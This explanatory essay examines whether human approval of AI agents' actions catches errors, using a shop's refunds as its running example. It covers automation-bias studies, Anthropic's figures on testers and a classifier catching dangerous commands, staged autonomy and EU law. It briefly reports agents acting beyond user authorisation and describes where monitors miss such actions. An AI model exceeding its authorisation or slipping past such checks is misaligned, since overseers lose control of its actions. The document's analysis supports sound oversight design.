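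Adding a second person may not reduce the bias. In a flight-simulator study described in *Check the box!*, two-person crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Participants did better when researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. In another simulator study, making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias.

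*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the best-known recent experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
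|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The system was simulated and made far more mistakes than a product that hospitals would buy, so the percentages don't apply to practice. A mammogram is also harder to judge than a refund, which an employee can check against a warehouse scan. But people accept software's mistakes in ordinary work too. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted the software's reading for a quarter of the heart recordings it had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

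According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. An employee who approves a reliable assistant's refunds between phone calls meets all three conditions by the end of a shift. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the system do not consistently reduce people's bias toward accepting its output, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

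### People who review agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran the agent on three tasks while it displayed its plan, its actions and screenshots. Participants working with the agent failed one of nine attempts to put a particular pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed an item the cart didn't contain.

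The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve other participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a moderate gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The same reasoning would justify approving the refund under the withdrawn policy, since the assistant searched for a policy, found one and applied it.

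In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a silent defect that the study's hidden checks did not catch, and sometimes had a defect that made those checks fail visibly. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence.

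The executor can reject a refund for a machine that the warehouse never received, so the employee never has to judge that case. As the fixed rules improve, a larger share of the errors that reach her are silent, such as a plausible but false story about a scratch.

### How often developers approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

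An experiment provides more direct evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran its automatic check, a classifier based on a language model, on the same commands. The published figures give this breakdown:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
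|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89.0%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each request reaches 50 in 25 minutes. By the earlier calculation, a $2 review of refunds costs more than it saves if the reviewer misses more than about two thirds of errors, and these testers missed 86%.

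Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work or an employee spending the shop's money. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The experiment therefore shows how badly routine approval can fail, but it doesn't reliably estimate the failure rate for a support team.

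In Anthropic's earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

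### When several agents share one person

An agent that asks a shared supervisor a question delays every other agent that needs her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this problem. Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information, which in the shop might be whether a manager has promised a customer an exception. In each period, the agent can search old records for it or do other work on the task, and it can also ask the supervisor. She is available with probability *a* in each period and answers one question at a time.

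Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. Suppose the agent has already asked, has no other work left, and the supervisor is busy. It should search again only if

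q(k) · (η + w/a) > c,

where c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the supervisor's time for an answer, and w the cost of each period's delay. A successful search saves her answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With p = 0.6, α = 0.5, a = 0.5, w = η = 1 and c = 0.1, the first search succeeds with a probability of 30% and the fifth with 4.3%. A sixth would succeed with only 2.2%, which no longer justifies its cost, so the agent should stop after five failures.

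An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask a person sooner. An idle agent loses time while it waits for an answer, so it may do better to search first, but an agent that still has to calculate a refund can ask at once and do the calculation while it waits. In one of the paper's examples, adding a single unit of such work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. A shop that judges its assistant by how rarely it asks would count this as worse performance, even though asking sooner lowers the total cost.

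Scoring each question separately cannot always put the queue in the right order, because the order of two questions can depend on what else is waiting. Suppose question A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer without help, while question B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the supervisor should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only she can answer, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third.

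Wang and colleagues propose a policy for deciding when to ask a person for information, based on how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18 to 31% lower than that of three standard rules and 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with language-model agents that handled purchases. But Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that the person never tires. The policy can help a shop decide when to interrupt a supervisor for missing information, but it can't predict whether she will notice a wrong refund.

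### Widening what the assistant may do

A shop doesn't have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing. It can give the assistant more authority in stages, separately for each kind of action:

| Stage | What the assistant does | What employees do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Logs the action it would take, and nothing runs | Handle every request as before |
| Drafts | Fills in the refund form | Check, correct and submit it |
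| Approval of each action | Submits a call that waits | Approve or reject it |
| Automatic action | Runs calls within fixed limits | Audit a random sample afterwards |

Shadow mode gives the cleanest comparison between employees' decisions and the assistant's proposals if employees can't see the proposals, because their decisions are then free of automation bias. Once employees work from the assistant's drafts, agreement may only mean that they accepted what was on the screen.

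Before the last stage, the shop needs a rule for when to return to an earlier one. Suppose an employee audits 50 automatic refunds a week, and the shop returns to approvals if she has found nine or more errors in the latest 300. Nine is just above the number expected at the break-even error rate of 2.9%. If the true rate is 1%, the rule triggers by chance in about 0.4% of samples of 300. If the rate has risen to 5%, it triggers in about 96%. But replacing all 300 refunds in the sample takes six weeks, so the shop also needs faster triggers. A changed returns policy, or a single wrong refund above a certain amount, could send the assistant back to shadow mode the same day.

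Few language-model systems in IT operations can make changes themselves. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that help staff deal with faults in online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two had been compared with existing practice in live operation. The researchers recommend starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test, and never claiming more for a system than was shown by the most realistic test it has passed.

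### A support desk that automated 45% of its sessions

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the researchers' company, T-Tech, built and uses for its own customer support. T-Tech is reporting on its own system, but it compared the system with human-only support on live traffic, in randomised groups of about 15,500 customers each.

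The company first recorded how its operators handled cases and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict their next step. The model then suggested steps, which operators accepted or corrected. The researchers used this feedback to train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether an important step was right. Next, the system carried out the steps the critic approved, but an operator still confirmed the end of each case. Finally, the company removed that confirmation for cases where the critic's score was high enough.

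The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Average operator time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39%. Operators who rated the outcomes without knowing which group they came from found no significant difference in quality. In a separate comparison, removing the final confirmation cut operator time from 188 to 150 seconds, again without a significant change in quality. (The paper calls this a 25% reduction, but its averages give 20%.)

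The 45% includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, and some of those customers may have given up. The threshold also suited the company's low-risk steps better than it would suit refunds. In the paper's example, operators had to agree with at least 90% of the steps the critic approved, while the shop needs 97.1% of its automatic refunds to be correct. Operators' agreement is also only a rough measure of correctness. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejected suggestions and attributed 37% of the rejections to operators' preferences or to optional steps. T-Tech still requires a person to approve irreversible account changes.

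The company sorts cases by topic into groups, each with its own model and critic. If the critic's accuracy, customer satisfaction or another measure falls too far in one group, that group returns to suggestions only, while the others stay automatic. Groups with few examples remain limited to suggestions until operators have given enough feedback.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) reports a smaller, less informative trial in IT support. Problems tended to take less time to resolve when an agent worked alongside operators, but the researchers acknowledge that their measurements were not conclusive.

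### How many trials without a failure

If each action is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in n actions is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest e that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 0.05:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is known as the rule of three. After 300 refunds without an error, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If it does find errors, it needs more trials to support the same claim:

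| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (break-even for refunds) | 100 | 160 | 220 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.03% (break-even for deletions) | 10,000 | 16,000 | 21,000 |

At 1,000 deletions a year, the shop would need ten years without a mistake.

The trials must resemble the requests the assistant will handle. If 30 of the 300 refunds concerned memberships, the shop knows only that the error rate for memberships is probably below 10%. The shop also can't keep restarting the trial after each failure until it gets a clean run, because an assistant with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 refunds without a mistake, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

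The strength of this evidence also depends on how many errors the approver notices. If she catches only a share d of them and finds none in n refunds, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(d·n). With d = 0.7, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 430 refunds instead of 300. If she catches as small a share as Anthropic's testers did, it takes about 2,200. At that rate, a thousand approved refunds are weaker evidence than 300 that an auditor has compared with the shop's records.

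### Why old evidence expires

The bound from the rule of three applies to the system the shop tested. Like the guarantee from conformal prediction, it may no longer hold once the model or the mix of requests changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent's tools can also change while the model's name stays the same.

Borovkov and colleagues found that the topics of customers' requests at T-Tech kept changing and that the company regularly revised its operators' scripts. They therefore retrain on recent cases and set the threshold again before restoring automatic action.

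Zhao and colleagues recommend withdrawing an agent's authority whenever the evidence, the tools or the permitted range of actions changes materially. The shop can reduce the work of retesting by running the new model on the audited requests without executing anything. An employee then needs to review only the cases where the model's proposal differs from the correct action. A good result is a reason to return to approvals or a small automatic trial sooner, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle new kinds of request.

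### What European law requires of the human

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person reach a human, express their view and contest the decision.

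Refusing a $200 refund would probably not count as significant for most customers, but closing an account that someone needs for her business might. Where the article applies, a token click of approval isn't enough to exempt a decision. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an assistant's recommendation might count as the decision if employees approve almost everything it recommends.

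Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A shop's support assistant would not normally be high-risk. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

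These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery.

### Does routine approval make actions safer?

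*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems in which people and agents work together should come before autonomous ones, because a person can clarify an ambiguous request, supply knowledge that the agent lacks and take responsibility for the result. It is a position paper and does not test whether people catch errors in practice. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes a company's system for running its recommendation software, gives a more specific reason to keep approvals. The company needs a record of who approved which change and when, so that it can trace a later failure to a decision.

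Such a record shows who approved an action, but not whether that person checked it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create an illusion of accountability. If an employee has 30 seconds to review each of 1,000 actions, blaming her for missing an error in one won't make later actions safer.

The case against routine approval rests mainly on results from Anthropic and T-Tech, two companies that benefit from automation. Both found that removing approval saved time without measurable harm. But both had first replaced it with an automatic check and limited what the agent could do, so neither result supports removing approval without a replacement. T-Tech's comparison also involved low-risk steps and lasted a week, so it could easily have missed a rare but serious mistake.

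People can oversee an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes data from Anthropic in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each action but interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. This works for a developer who is watching and can restore an earlier version of the code. The shop's employee would have one day to catch a refund before it reaches the payment provider.

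The shop could therefore stop requiring approval for tickets, audit a sample of its refunds, and use the time it saves to review deletions. At 1,000 deletion requests a year, it receives about four each working day. An employee can spend ten minutes on each one, checking for open orders herself and phoning the customer if anything is unclear, and the work takes 40 minutes a day. She also sees too few requests to get into the habit of approving them without checking.
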